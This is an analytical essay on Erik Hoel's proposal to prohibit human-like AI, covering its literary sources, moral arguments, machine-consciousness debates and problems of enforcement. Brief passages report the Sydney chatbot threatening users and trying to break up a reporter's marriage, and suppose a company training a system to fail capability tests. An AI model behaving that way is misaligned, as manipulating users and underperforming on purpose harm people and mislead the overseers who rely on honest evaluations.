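# Erik Hoel's "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI" and the case for prohibition

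## What did Hoel propose, and where does the phrase come from?

Erik Hoel, an American neuroscientist and novelist, published the essay "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI" on June 30, 2021 in his online newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel wanted to prohibit artificial intelligence that resembles a human mind and leave more specialised AI alone, mainly because he considered human-like AI "immoral in and of itself".

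The phrase "Butlerian Jihad" comes from Frank Herbert's 1965 science-fiction novel *Dune*. In the novel's backstory, it is a revolt in which people destroyed their thinking machines and then made it a religious offence to build new ones. Hoel's subtitle uses a more ordinary model, describing the essay as "a proposal to ban AI research by treating it like human-animal hybrids".

Hoel wrote his doctorate on the neuroscience of consciousness, which is relevant to his proposal because the machines he had in mind might be conscious and there is no agreed way to tell. "We currently lack a scientific theory of consciousness", he noted in the essay.

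### What the ban would cover

Hoel divided AI into strong and weak. Strong AI, as he used the term, has general, human-like intelligence and may be conscious. Weak AI does particular tasks, such as ranking search results or steering a car. (Philosophers often use "strong AI" instead for the thesis that running the right program is enough for having a mind, a sense John Searle introduced in 1980.) In the comments under the essay, Hoel told a reader that there was "no stopping weak AI, which will permeate our lives", but that strong AI "may be stoppable".

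The ban is narrower than the words "AI research" in the subtitle suggest, but some readers took the subtitle literally. One asked why anybody would outlaw current AI, much of which the reader considered fancy statistics, and Hoel answered by pointing to his distinction. The science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries (2021), in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*, counted self-driving cars among the things the world would lose. De Vries defended this broad reading by arguing that nobody can predict which systems will become conscious, so only a halt to all AI research would be sure to work. Hoel's solution, in a passage that de Vries quotes, was to require developers to show that their system was specialised and "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are".

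Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can reason across most subjects as a human can, whether or not it is conscious. Hoel mostly used "AGI" from 2023 on. His earlier term, by contrast, combined ability and consciousness, and a reader objected in the comments that neither requires the other. Hoel agreed that consciousness was "the wild card here" but thought that intelligence alone would raise moral problems too. His proposed ban therefore doesn't depend on machines turning out to be conscious.

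Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. Hoel took it seriously, and told one reader that AI safety should eventually get as much attention as climate change and nuclear weapons. But he did not want the case for a ban to depend on this risk.

Hoel was writing about a machine that nobody had built. In mid-2021 the leading public example of a general-purpose system was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 produced text by repeatedly predicting what was likely to come next, and it could write a passable paragraph on most subjects without separate training for each. ChatGPT, which brought such models to a mass public, came out seventeen months later. Hoel judged that the best systems of the day, including GPT-3, were "not in the Strong category yet, although they may be getting close". One reader, who worked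 in technology, understood Hoel to be saying that strong AI was very unlikely, and agreed that it was improbable in the immediate future.

When pressed in the comments about where GPT-3 belonged, Hoel wrote that pretty much all existing AI was weak, perhaps with the exception of language systems like GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "definitely isn't strong". He set it apart because it was a move towards generality. His two categories therefore had a gap between them from the start, and the most advanced public system of the time fell into it. That matters little for an essayist, but a legislator would have to decide whether such a system counts as weak or strong.

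The comparison in the subtitle is with human-animal hybrids. Human cloning is the more familiar case of forbidden biology, and it is easy to substitute it from memory, but hybrids are what Hoel named. Strictly, a hybrid combines human and animal at fertilisation, while a chimera mixes cells from the two; in ordinary speech "hybrid" covers both. The choice fits the moral ground of the proposal. A person can object to making a part-human animal without expecting the animal to hurt anyone, because the objection is to bringing such a creature into being at all. An analogy with nuclear weapons would have put the weight on danger. (Hoel did turn to arms control in the comments, but there he wanted evidence that bans can work.)

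### Butler's machines

"Butlerian" traces back past Herbert to Samuel Butler, an English writer who was living in New Zealand in the early 1860s. On June 13, 1863, the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed a letter signed "Cellarius" under the heading "Darwin among the Machines". The letter, which reappeared in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, applies Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, then less than four years in print, to machinery.

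Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life. In his account, they all descend from the lever, and usefulness to people shapes them as natural selection shapes plants and animals. The pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines also develop far faster than living things, and people keep increasing the machines' power to regulate themselves, which will be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". Butler concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

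Butler expects the machines that succeed us to treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He thinks we will probably be better off than in our present wild state, though we will lose our supremacy. After describing this cheerful future at some length, he abruptly demands that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" against every machine of every sort. He argues that if anyone says this is impossible, that proves our servitude has already begun.

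Butler's demand is hard to take at face value, because the letter is plainly meant to amuse. He signs off by presenting the whole subject "gratis to the members of the Philosophical Society". But the dependence he describes is not a silly idea, and he kept working on it. According to his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865, rewrote it again, and made it part of the novel, which came out in the last days of March 1872.

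Butler's *Erewhon* is a satire about a traveller in an unknown country whose people have kept machines in museums since a revolution five hundred years earlier. A learned man had written a book against machinery, and the country split into machinists and anti-machinists. The civil war that followed is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists fought with every known improvement in weapons and invented some new ones. After they won, they wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics.

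The narrator translates the book that led to the machines' destruction, and its argument is closer to Hoel's concerns than anything in the letter. Its author begins with the early earth, a hot, lifeless ball slowly cooling, where no observer would have predicted consciousness, yet it arose. Machines may have little consciousness now, the author argues, but a mollusc doesn't have much either, and machines have advanced enormously in a thousand years while animals have barely changed. No one can say where consciousness starts, either. A plant that closes on a fly and ignores a raindrop behaves as if it knew its own interest. The author therefore asks, "Is it not safer to nip the mischief in the bud" and forbid machines any further progress? This argument for prohibition is based on what machines might become, and it rests on an ignorance about consciousness that Hoel still faced a century and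 a half later.

Some reviewers thought Butler was ridiculing Darwin. He denied it in the preface to the second edition, professing "the most profound admiration" for Darwin, and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". They were aimed at another book, which he hinted at but would not name. The first prohibition of thinking machines in this lineage was therefore an exercise in how far a clever bad argument can go. This doesn't weaken Hoel's argument, which needs its own assessment, but it does mean Butler is not an authority for it.

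### Herbert's commandment

Herbert writes very little about the revolt. *Dune* takes place thousands of years after it, among people who take its results for granted, and the fullest account is a glossary entry, which Sci Phi Journal reproduces. The entry describes a "crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" that lasted ninety-three years. The crusade's chief commandment is preserved in the scripture of Herbert's universe: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

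Herbert does not explain the name in that entry. Sci Phi Journal and Plough's *maniacal visions* both treat it as an allusion to Samuel Butler, the author of *Erewhon*. This is likely, because Herbert and Butler both imagine a society that fought a ruinous war over machines long ago and still lives under the resulting ban. Hoel's essay also explains the derivation.

Readers disagree about whether the rebels were fighting people or machines. In the opening chapter of *Dune*, a member of a powerful religious order explains that people once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* also describes the oppressors as human, tracing the revolt to a ruling class of technocrats that arose because everyone else had come to rely on the machines. Plough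 instead describes a war between man and thinking machines that "endeavored to replace humanity".

The second version owes much to a prequel trilogy by Frank Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson. In its first novel, *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), the last free humans fight a crusade against the thinking machines themselves. In the comments on Hoel's essay, one reader recalled a long war against AIs in *Dune*, and another objected that the war against evil robots appeared only in the "execrable" later novels.

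The protest is mostly right about the original books. The glossary does list conscious robots among the targets, so the crusaders destroyed some fairly advanced machines, but Frank Herbert's characters remember depending on machines, not being ruled by robots. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981) the emperor Leto II remarks that "the target of the Jihad was a machine-attitude as much as the machines". The civilisation that follows the revolt trains people to do what computers had done. Mentats, for example, serve noble houses as living calculators. People in that world may use a spaceship or a loading machine, which extends what a body can do, but not a machine that thinks on their behalf. One of Hoel's commenters made much the same point with the example of a grandfather who can no longer drive and would be happier driving himself, even though his grandchildren take him wherever he wants to go.

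### Which revolt did Hoel mean?

Hoel's argument differs somewhat from both stories. The robot war is about danger, and Hoel thought predictions of danger were too easily countered by predictions of the opposite. He thought people could argue as well for a future of endless leisure and excellent medical care as for one in which robots hunt people to death. The story about human masters is a complaint about power, which a government could address without prohibition, by breaking up the companies that own the machines or giving everyone access to them. Sharing strong AI more fairly would not help if it is wrong in itself.

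The commandment was the part Hoel could use. It forbids making a machine, regardless of who owns it or what it later does, and defines the forbidden machine by its likeness to a human mind. Both features apply directly to a ban on strong AI. In these respects, Frank Herbert's version fits the essay better than the prequels do, although Hoel borrowed the rule without the grievance behind it.

Hoel also narrowed the rule from computers in general, which Herbert's crusaders targeted, to machines with general, human-like minds. He proposed acting without waiting for a catastrophe. One commenter pointed out that the people of *Dune* adopted their rule only after the peril had become real to them, and suspected that we would do the same.

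## Is building human-like AI wrong in itself?

Hoel's moral case for the ban has four premises:

1. People can argue as well for an AI utopia as for an AI catastrophe, so adding up expected benefits and harms cannot justify a ban.
2. The process of making strong AI would produce failed minds, and some of them might suffer.
3. The finished product would be wrong too, because its owners would in effect keep slaves.
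4. A mind that did not evolve is an abomination.

Hoel used the premise about forecasts to set aside the usual way of arguing about AI, but it gives no reason for a ban. His case therefore depends on his moral reasons, which are separate, so one can fail without weakening the others. He did not give them equal weight, since he thought the wrongness of strong AI itself was "far more important than the process" of making it.

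Suffering requires consciousness, and on most views so does being a slave, since something without experiences has no life of its own for an owner to take over. The abomination premise doesn't require consciousness, so it is the only one of Hoel's moral reasons that could apply to a machine with a human range of abilities but no consciousness. Hoel wanted his ban to cover that machine as well.

### Weighing the forecasts

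Expected-value reasoning means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and comparing the totals. One reader replied to Hoel in the comments that the benefits of AI will still be available in a hundred or a thousand years, and suggested pausing for a few centuries to assess the risks.

The reader's point can be stated precisely. Let U be the value of a utopia and p its probability, and let C be the loss in a catastrophe and q its probability. Building now is worth pU − qC. Suppose that waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe to r, leaves the probability of utopia unchanged, and loses D by delaying the benefits. Waiting is worth pU − rC − D, which is better than building now whenever (q − r)C is greater than D. The term pU is the same in both cases and cancels, so it doesn't matter that optimists and pessimists argue equally well. The choice depends on whether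 waiting makes AI safer and how much people lose in the meantime.

A permanent ban is harder to defend on expected value because it gives up the utopia altogether. It beats building now only if qC is greater than pU, a comparison Hoel thought nobody could settle. If the forecasts are as evenly matched as he supposed, his premise holds against expected-value arguments for prohibition but not against those for a long pause.

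He may not have seen them as evenly matched. When another reader wrote that even a "successfully aligned" AI, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intend, would take humanity into "an abominable world", Hoel answered that this was "pretty much exactly how I feel". His answer suggests that he had already discounted the utopia. By 2023 his main argument was the danger of extinction.

### Minds that fail in the making

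Four months before Hoel's essay, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger published a fuller version of the worry about process in *Artificial Suffering* (2021). Hoel had met Metzinger once, in 2010, but learned of his campaign from a reader and was glad to hear of it.

Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He starts from the principle that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber people, so a mistake could be enormous and irreversible. There is no good theory of consciousness or of suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk, and he considers it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. The date is provisional, because better research could end the ban early or extend it.

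Metzinger also proposed four necessary conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, represent some of its own states as bad, and be unable to distance itself from those representations. He calls the last condition transparency. A person in pain experiences the pain as real and as their own, and doesn't notice that the brain is representing it. On his account, if engineers could block any one of these conditions, the machine would not suffer, even if it were conscious. Metzinger doesn't claim that the four together guarantee suffering. But until people know more, he would give moral consideration to any system with a conscious model of itself, even a crude one.

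Metzinger's moratorium and Hoel's ban would cover different machines. Metzinger holds that all and only sentient beings have moral standing, and he sees no necessary link between sentience and intelligence. His moratorium would cover an unintelligent program that suffered intensely, but Hoel's ban might not, because it targets general, human-like ability. Hoel would reject a brilliant machine with no experiences, while Metzinger would accept it as long as building it did not knowingly risk creating consciousness.

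*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's proposal unsound as formulated and says it stems from a category error. The paper describes him as arguing that conscious artefacts would bring an explosion of human-like suffering, which is a stronger claim than he made. Metzinger writes of a risk, and he thinks machine suffering might be so unlike ours that we could not imagine or detect it.

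One of Hoel's readers doubted that making artificial minds could cause more harm than evolution has inflicted on trillions of our ancestors. Metzinger accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. He regards evolution as the first explosion of suffering on Earth and wants to prevent a second. He seems right, at least on this point. Researchers can choose what they make, so the greater harm done by evolution, which involved no choice, doesn't excuse any harm they cause.

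De Vries, in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*, agreed that people shouldn't create abominations but thought other considerations could outweigh this. His main comparison is with having children. Healthy parents sometimes have a miscarriage or a terminally ill child, but people don't conclude that humans should stop reproducing. He also lists neurodivergent children, who don't belong with these cases. The analogy is weaker than it looks because prospective parents have a good idea of the odds, can recognise a child in distress, and often know how to help, while the makers of the first conscious machine would lack this knowledge. But the analogy shows that a chance of producing a suffering mind cannot by itself make creation wrong. Hoel also needs the claim that the chance is high or unknown, which Metzinger makes.

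### Robotic slaves

Hoel asked what anyone would do with strong AI "besides effectively have robotic slaves". A reader asked why this would be immoral, since "they are machines, not humans", and suspected Hoel of unacknowledged Christianity.

Being a machine doesn't settle the question, though. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* starts from the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. It then argues that there could be AIs with no such difference from humans, and that they would deserve similar consideration. A reader who objects would have to say what machines necessarily lack. If the answer is consciousness, the objection holds only for machines that aren't conscious.

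The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, reaches a conclusion close to Hoel's but argues for it more carefully. She agrees that we shouldn't own moral subjects, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. But she argues that, given political and economic realities, we will own whatever we manufacture. She concludes that we should build only robots that lack the traits that would make them moral subjects.

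This addresses an obvious way around Hoel's premise, which is to build the machines and then free them, because Bryson expects the makers to keep them. But her argument supports a much narrower ban than his, because she denies that intelligence, in the simple sense of connecting perception to action, makes something a moral subject. A company could build a machine as capable as it liked if it could leave out whatever gives a being moral standing. The ban's practical problems include whether a company could leave those traits out and how an inspector would test for them.

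### The charge of abomination

Hoel called strong AI "an abomination" and "not an evolved being". Several readers disputed the connection between these two claims. One wrote that people can make things better than evolution has. Another, writing as a Christian, argued that evolution consists of time, matter and unguided chance, none of which is moral, so having evolved could hardly make a being good. Metzinger gives this objection some scientific support. He writes that natural selection shaped our moods to benefit our genes, often at the expense of our happiness.

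In the comments, Hoel gave a stronger argument than the appeal to origins. He thought it extremely unlikely that an AI would have the mind of "a warm fuzzy mammal capable of love". On this version, evolution matters because humans evolved in groups that rewarded care for others, and a machine would not share that history. But this is a prediction about what artificial minds will be like. If the problem is that they may be cold and therefore dangerous, Hoel is relying on the kind of forecast he had set aside. And if the machine turned out to be kind, he would have to drop his objection or explain what was still wrong with the machine.

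Another reader objected that similar arguments about human exceptionalism had helped to ban embryonic stem-cell research and excuse the abuse of animals. Someone else asked whether the stem-cell ban was supposed to be a bad thing. That reply is fair, since the objection can only persuade people who already think the research was acceptable. But the objection is still a problem for Hoel, who chose human-animal hybrids as his model. Many people find hybrids repugnant, but many also once felt that way about medical techniques they now accept. Without a reason behind the repugnance, nobody can tell which reactions to trust.

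Loyalty to our own kind might be why building human-like AI is wrong. One commenter saw nothing metaphysically special about humans but wrote that *Homo sapiens* had mattered a great deal to the Neanderthals, and that we shouldn't make ourselves extinct. That view doesn't require any belief about the moral authority of evolution. But it applies only if the machines would replace us or change human life beyond recognition, so it makes strong AI wrong because of what it would do to people, not in itself.

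Another reader suggested that we might owe it to future artificial minds to create them. De Vries also emphasized this idea. He imagined perhaps billions of healthy AIs that would clean the oceans or crew starships, and asked whether their happiness would justify the sacrifice of a first generation of "monsters and misfits". Hoel replied to the reader that future artificial minds might be closer to insects than to mammals. He asked how much we would owe "a synthetic hive-mind that cares nothing for its members", and was not sure that sentience was good in itself. The reader then said they didn't really believe in such an obligation.

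A simpler answer is that a being who never exists cannot be wronged. People who accept a duty to create happy machines would also need to explain why there is no similar duty to have as many happy children as possible. Hoel's own answer, that artificial minds may be so alien that we owe them little, makes it less obvious that using them as servants would be a grave wrong, or that their failed predecessors would matter much. He can keep both positions by saying that nobody knows which sort of mind would appear, but then he is arguing for caution, as Metzinger does, and no longer claiming that every strong AI is wrong in itself.

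One commenter asked whether it is too late to call a machine an abomination once it is conscious and has a life story. A ban on creating such beings could still be justified, because it concerns what the makers do. But such a ban wouldn't imply that the being itself deserves worse treatment, just as disapproval of human cloning is no reason to mistreat a clone.

### Lives saved on the road

The main practical drawback of the ban that de Vries raised was the loss of self-driving cars. Traffic killed about 1.35 million people worldwide in 2016. If self-driving cars prevented 10% of such deaths, which de Vries considered very conservative, they would save 135,000 lives a year. But the 10% is an assumption, and the cars were not ready to achieve that reduction in 2021.

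Even if accepted in full, de Vries's figure is a weak objection to a ban that would still allow AI for specialised tasks such as driving. He added up the good that AI could do, "weak or strong", but such a ban would forgo only the extra good that strong AI would do beyond what weak AI could manage alone. His figure is relevant only if safe driving turns out to need general intelligence, or if, as he believed, preventing conscious machines requires stopping all AI research.

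The extra good may still be large, and it looks larger now than in 2021. General-purpose language models can do work that once seemed to require many separate tools. In *Don't dethrone consciousness!* (June 2026), Hoel acknowledged that they could complete long programming tasks and discuss most subjects, although he thought their practical effect still lagged behind their test scores. A critic of the ban today would make a stronger case by citing what general systems contribute to medicine or science instead of using the example of cars.

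How much such benefits matter depends on the kind of wrong involved. Few people would accept slavery because it made goods cheaper, and Hoel could argue that cheaper goods don't justify building conscious machines either. It would be harder to reject a machine if 135,000 lives a year were at stake, especially if the only objection was that it had not evolved.

### Hoel's later views on machine consciousness

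In *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person* (February 2023), Hoel wrote that language models were "probably not conscious", though he couldn't rule it out. He argued that a system that acts intelligently is intelligent, because intelligence is a matter of what a system does. But he thought consciousness couldn't be inferred from behavior in the same way, because for any system that behaves as if it were conscious, there could be another that behaves identically but is unconscious according to a given theory.

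Hoel still worried about enslaving AI. Microsoft had just released a chatbot, Sydney, that threatened users and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Hoel was uncomfortable that the company might be altering a sentient being to make it "a more perfect slave". He asked whether a 5% chance of sentience would be low enough to ignore, or 1%, but gave no cutoff. This argument relies on probabilities and possible harms, much like the reasoning he had set aside in 2021, but it suits a case where nobody knows whether there is a victim.

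By September 2025 Hoel was more worried about people who believed in conscious chatbots. The AI company Anthropic had let some of its Claude models end distressing conversations, in case the models had welfare to protect. In *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious*, Hoel opposed such "exit rights". He compared a chatbot to an actor, whose character can speak intelligently without having a separate consciousness. He also looked at the conversations that models had chosen to leave, including a request to role-play finding a six-month-old tuna sandwich. He argued that even if the models had experiences, conversation alone would cause only slight pain in a being with no body to feel sick. He still wanted scientists to test AI for consciousness.

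Hoel's tuna sandwich argument is a good answer to someone who fears that chatbots are in agony, but it doesn't answer the charge of slavery, because a slave with a comfortable life is still a slave. To answer that charge, Hoel needed the stronger claim that there is nobody there to be owned, and he argued for it a few months later.

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, turned his earlier point about identical behaviour into an argument that today's deployed models have no experiences at all. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what they infer from the system's behaviour, such as a person's report of seeing red. Hoel imagines replacing the language model with a gigantic lookup table that lists the output the model would give for each input. The behaviour is unchanged, so the inference must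 be too. If the theory predicts that the table is unconscious, prediction and inference disagree and the theory is false. If it predicts that the table is conscious, it can only be relying on behaviour. Hoel calls such a theory trivial, because its predictions come from the same source as the evidence and no experiment could contradict it. He concludes that no testable, informative theory could count these models as conscious.

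Hoel thinks this argument doesn't apply to humans because they learn continually, and a fixed table cannot stand in for a system that changes with each experience. A deployed language model does not change in this way, and has to process the whole conversation again before each reply.

In his plain-language account, *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, Hoel said that he was no longer talking about probabilities. That is too confident. Moving from "no informative theory could count it as conscious" to "it is not conscious" requires assuming that a scientifically informative theory of consciousness exists, as the paper openly states. The blogger jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that the proof also assumes two major positions are false: illusionism, roughly the view that our sense of having private inner experience is mistaken, and interactionist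 dualism, the view that a non-physical mind affects the body. If the argument shows only that nobody could ever test for consciousness in a language model, Metzinger's reason for caution remains, because he was responding to ignorance.

But if Hoel is right, the slavery premise doesn't apply to the chatbots people now use, however capable they become, as long as they stay fixed after training. The premise about failed minds keeps more of its force, because Hoel says his disproof doesn't rule out consciousness during training in the same way, though he doesn't think training alone is likely to produce it. He also leaves open whether other kinds of AI could be conscious, including future models that learn continually. On his account, continual learning is necessary for consciousness but not enough to guarantee it. AI researchers are already trying to build models that learn this way, and both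 premises would next apply to those models.

The abomination premise is weaker. In June 2026, just after the birth of his third child, Hoel wrote that she would do almost nothing useful for months but was still valuable. He suggested that people might come to define themselves by their capacity for experience and cede much of their intellectual superiority to machines. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a human-like intelligence is an abomination even when it is unconscious. He now worried that AI might move the running of civilisation from conscious beings to unconscious ones, and that people might stop caring about consciousness. Both are possible consequences of building such machines, and both depend partly on how people use them.

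## Could such a ban be written and enforced?

Hoel's rule would put the burden of proof on developers. A company would have to show that its system is specialised, is not conscious in the way humans are, and "can't pass certain general tests".

### Testing a machine that already exists

De Vries pointed out in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* that nobody can run such a test until the system exists. If the system passes, the forbidden mind already exists, and its makers must either "euthanise" it or keep it. Both options are especially awkward for Hoel, because destroying the machine might kill a conscious being and keeping it would give the company what it wanted.

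A ban based on danger faces less difficulty here. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a new federal agency that would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Few people would object to destroying a machine they thought might otherwise kill them.

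Developers could test a system at intervals during training and stop at the first sign of generality. That would help, but a system's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the company may have trained the system to fail. De Vries also suspected that the forbidden abilities would be closely connected to the ones the developer wanted.

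A current general-purpose language model submitted for approval would pass many general tests, and its makers sell it as a model that isn't specialised. In February 2023 Hoel already thought ChatGPT was arguably "more general in its intelligence than any human alive", though often wrong. The company submitting the model might meet only the condition on consciousness, by citing Hoel's later argument that fixed language models have no experiences. Approval requires meeting all three conditions, so the rule would forbid the model, along with every major chatbot since 2022. Hoel proposed the ban before anyone had built such a system, and enforcing it as worded would now require recalling existing products.

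A self-driving car raises the opposite problem. Its software is plainly specialised, but by Hoel's own argument its maker couldn't prove from its behaviour that it is "absolutely not conscious". Read strictly, the rule would therefore stop weak AI too. A sensible regulator would presume that specialised systems aren't conscious, but then generality would decide nearly every case and the consciousness condition would add very little.

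One reader on The Intrinsic Perspective doubted that the line would hold even if people accepted it. The reader argued that work on permitted systems, such as self-driving cars, also improves the building blocks of strong AI, and that once everyone has these, building strong AI may be too easy and too profitable to prevent. Another reader expected AI to take over human capacities one at a time, wherever that was profitable, perhaps without anyone ever deliberately taking the step to strong AI. Hoel agreed that this gradual takeover would happen and thought it would provoke a backlash, "perhaps legislative", before strong AI arrived.

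### What the law does about hybrids

Human-animal hybrids, Hoel's legal model, were regulated more loosely in 2021 than his subtitle suggests. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, as amended in 2008, lets licensed scientists create embryos that mix human and animal material, but they may not keep one beyond fourteen days or place it in a woman or an animal. The United States had no federal law against such research. Since 2015 its National Institutes of Health had declined to fund experiments that put human stem cells into very early animal embryos, but privately funded laboratories could still do them. Japan changed its guidelines in 2019 to let researchers seek approval to bring animals with human cells to term. Less than three months before Hoel's essay, Chinese and American scientists reported keeping monkey embryos with human cells alive for nearly three weeks.

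Human cloning is a better precedent for Hoel. Britain and many other countries outlaw reproductive cloning, though the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it isn't binding and the United States has no federal ban. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace counts cloning and genetically altering humans among the valuable technologies that countries barely pursue, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

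These rules have held best where few people wanted the forbidden thing. Hardly anyone needs a cloned child, but chimeras might one day supply organs for transplant, and governments have relaxed the rules on them. Strong AI would be far more useful still. It also doesn't provoke the revulsion that protects the rules on cloning, since people who would recoil from a part-human animal talk to chatbots every day.

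However, far fewer organisations can train a leading AI model than can run a fertility laboratory, and a large data centre is much harder to hide than an embryo. The fourteen-day limit is well drafted because an inspector can apply it without deciding when an embryo acquires moral standing. A ban on strong AI would need an equivalent limit.

### Warheads and germs

In the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, a reader who grew up during the Cold War said they saw no encouraging lessons in that period. Hoel replied that the number of nuclear warheads had fallen from 30,000 to around 1,700 viable ones, and that no major state had an ongoing bioweapons programme, although they "easily could".

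Hoel's warhead figures fit only the American arsenal, and they compare the whole stockpile at its peak with roughly the part on active deployment. The full American stockpile was 3,750 warheads in 2020, still almost nine-tenths below the peak, so the correction doesn't weaken his argument much. The bigger problem is that the nuclear powers agreed to reduce their stocks of a weapon they already had, and all of them kept some, while a ban on strong AI requires that nobody build it at all.

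Hoel's claim about the bioweapons ban was too strong, although the ban does set the limit at zero. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran an enormous secret programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. In its 2021 compliance report, the US State Department judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, an accusation Russia denies. The convention has probably made bioweapons disreputable, which is valuable, but it has no inspectors and couldn't stop a determined government from cheating.

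### How many builders are there?

Hoel's best argument that a ban is feasible is that it would need to restrain very few organisations. In 2021 he appealed to scaling laws, the observed pattern that language models improve as developers use more computing power and data. He thought these laws meant that only the largest technology companies could train such systems, and governments routinely regulate large companies.

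Hoel developed the point in *I am Bing, and I am evil* in February 2023, noting that the most advanced models cost millions to train and needed experts who cost millions to hire. He borrowed a distinction from George Orwell, who wrote in 1945 that the atom bomb would have had very different effects if it had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock instead of as costly as a battleship. Hoel argued that advanced AI could be contained as long as it stayed closer to the battleship in cost, and he expected its cost to grow.

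This argument treats two different costs as one. The price of training the best model in the world has kept rising, but the price of reaching any given level of ability falls as chips and methods improve. A ban on strong AI would set a fixed limit on ability. If reaching that limit costs as much as a battleship this year, it will cost less every year afterwards, and there will be more organisations to watch as more of them can afford it.

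Hoel dismissed the idea that armies would build AGI, saying they lacked the talent and the data. He had worked on projects with American military funding and found that the money went to academics, who could no longer afford AGI research. He joked that Microsoft, unlike a nuclear state, "does not have an army". But an army can hire the company that trains the models, and a government that thinks its security depends on that company will be reluctant to close it.

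Hoel thought Chinese companies had often copied published techniques and might not make the next breakthrough. He also thought the Communist Party wanted "a Chinese future" and not an AI future, and might shut down AGI projects if it saw how hard they were to control. As a precedent, he said China had abruptly shut down Bitcoin mining in 2017. In fact, China closed its Bitcoin exchanges that year and banned mining in 2021. Cambridge researchers estimated that by early 2022 about a fifth of the world's mining was happening there again, so the government was willing to impose a ban, but miners were able to evade it.

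By late 2026 his view of Chinese companies looked too dismissive. They make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and those models are only months behind the strongest American systems. Even if a law stopped a company from training new models, it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

People disagree about how independent the Chinese companies are. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six of them of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that one American official saw this as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, an American halt would slow China as well, because there would be no better models to copy. Hoel's remark about copying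 would then support his case more than he realised.

His guess about the Party has some support too. China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned the same month that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But safety standards regulate AI, and a government that writes them usually expects the industry to continue.

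### The race objection

De Vries thought some countries would never sign a treaty against strong AI. He expected North Korea to see everyone else's restraint as an opportunity, so he preferred to let "more enlightened civilisations" take the lead. Hoel's point about cost is a fair answer to the worry about North Korea, which can't train a leading model, but not to the same worry about China.

The blogger Scott Alexander examined the same worry in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He granted that regulation can stop an industry, citing American restrictions on nuclear power. As Grace summarises his objections, a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies. Less careful companies would then develop advanced AI first, and coordinating the whole world to prevent this seems extremely difficult.

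Grace replied that an AI race may not be an arms race at all. She imagines two players with ten units of wealth each. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has. It then pays to build whatever the rival does. But suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose everything. One player's expected gains and losses become:

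| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player builds** | −1 | −6 |

Each player's best policy is now to do whatever the other does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to switch, whereas in an arms race each would.

Grace says she made these numbers up, but they are easy to vary. Let *d* be the probability of disaster. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*d* and holding back is worth 0, so mutual restraint is stable when *d* is above 45%. If the rival is building, joining in is worth −1 − 10*d* and holding back is worth −10, so restraint is better only when *d* is above 90%.

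If a disaster means a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, since extinction is worse than losing a war, the first threshold drops to about 8%. That is within the 5–10% chance of human extinction that Grace attributes to the median AI researcher in surveys. The second threshold stays at 90%, because a player who holds back while the rival builds is exposed to the same disaster. In the model, a second builder adds no risk. If racing makes everyone more careless, this threshold would be lower. So a ban can hold even when the risk is fairly modest, but only if each side can check that the other is complying.

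In a more elaborate model, Grace lets players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into speed, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half the value of one side's safety work passes to the other. She finds the best response is still to put all effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. The result depends heavily on her assumptions, but it shows that a rival's decision to race doesn't automatically mean we must race too.

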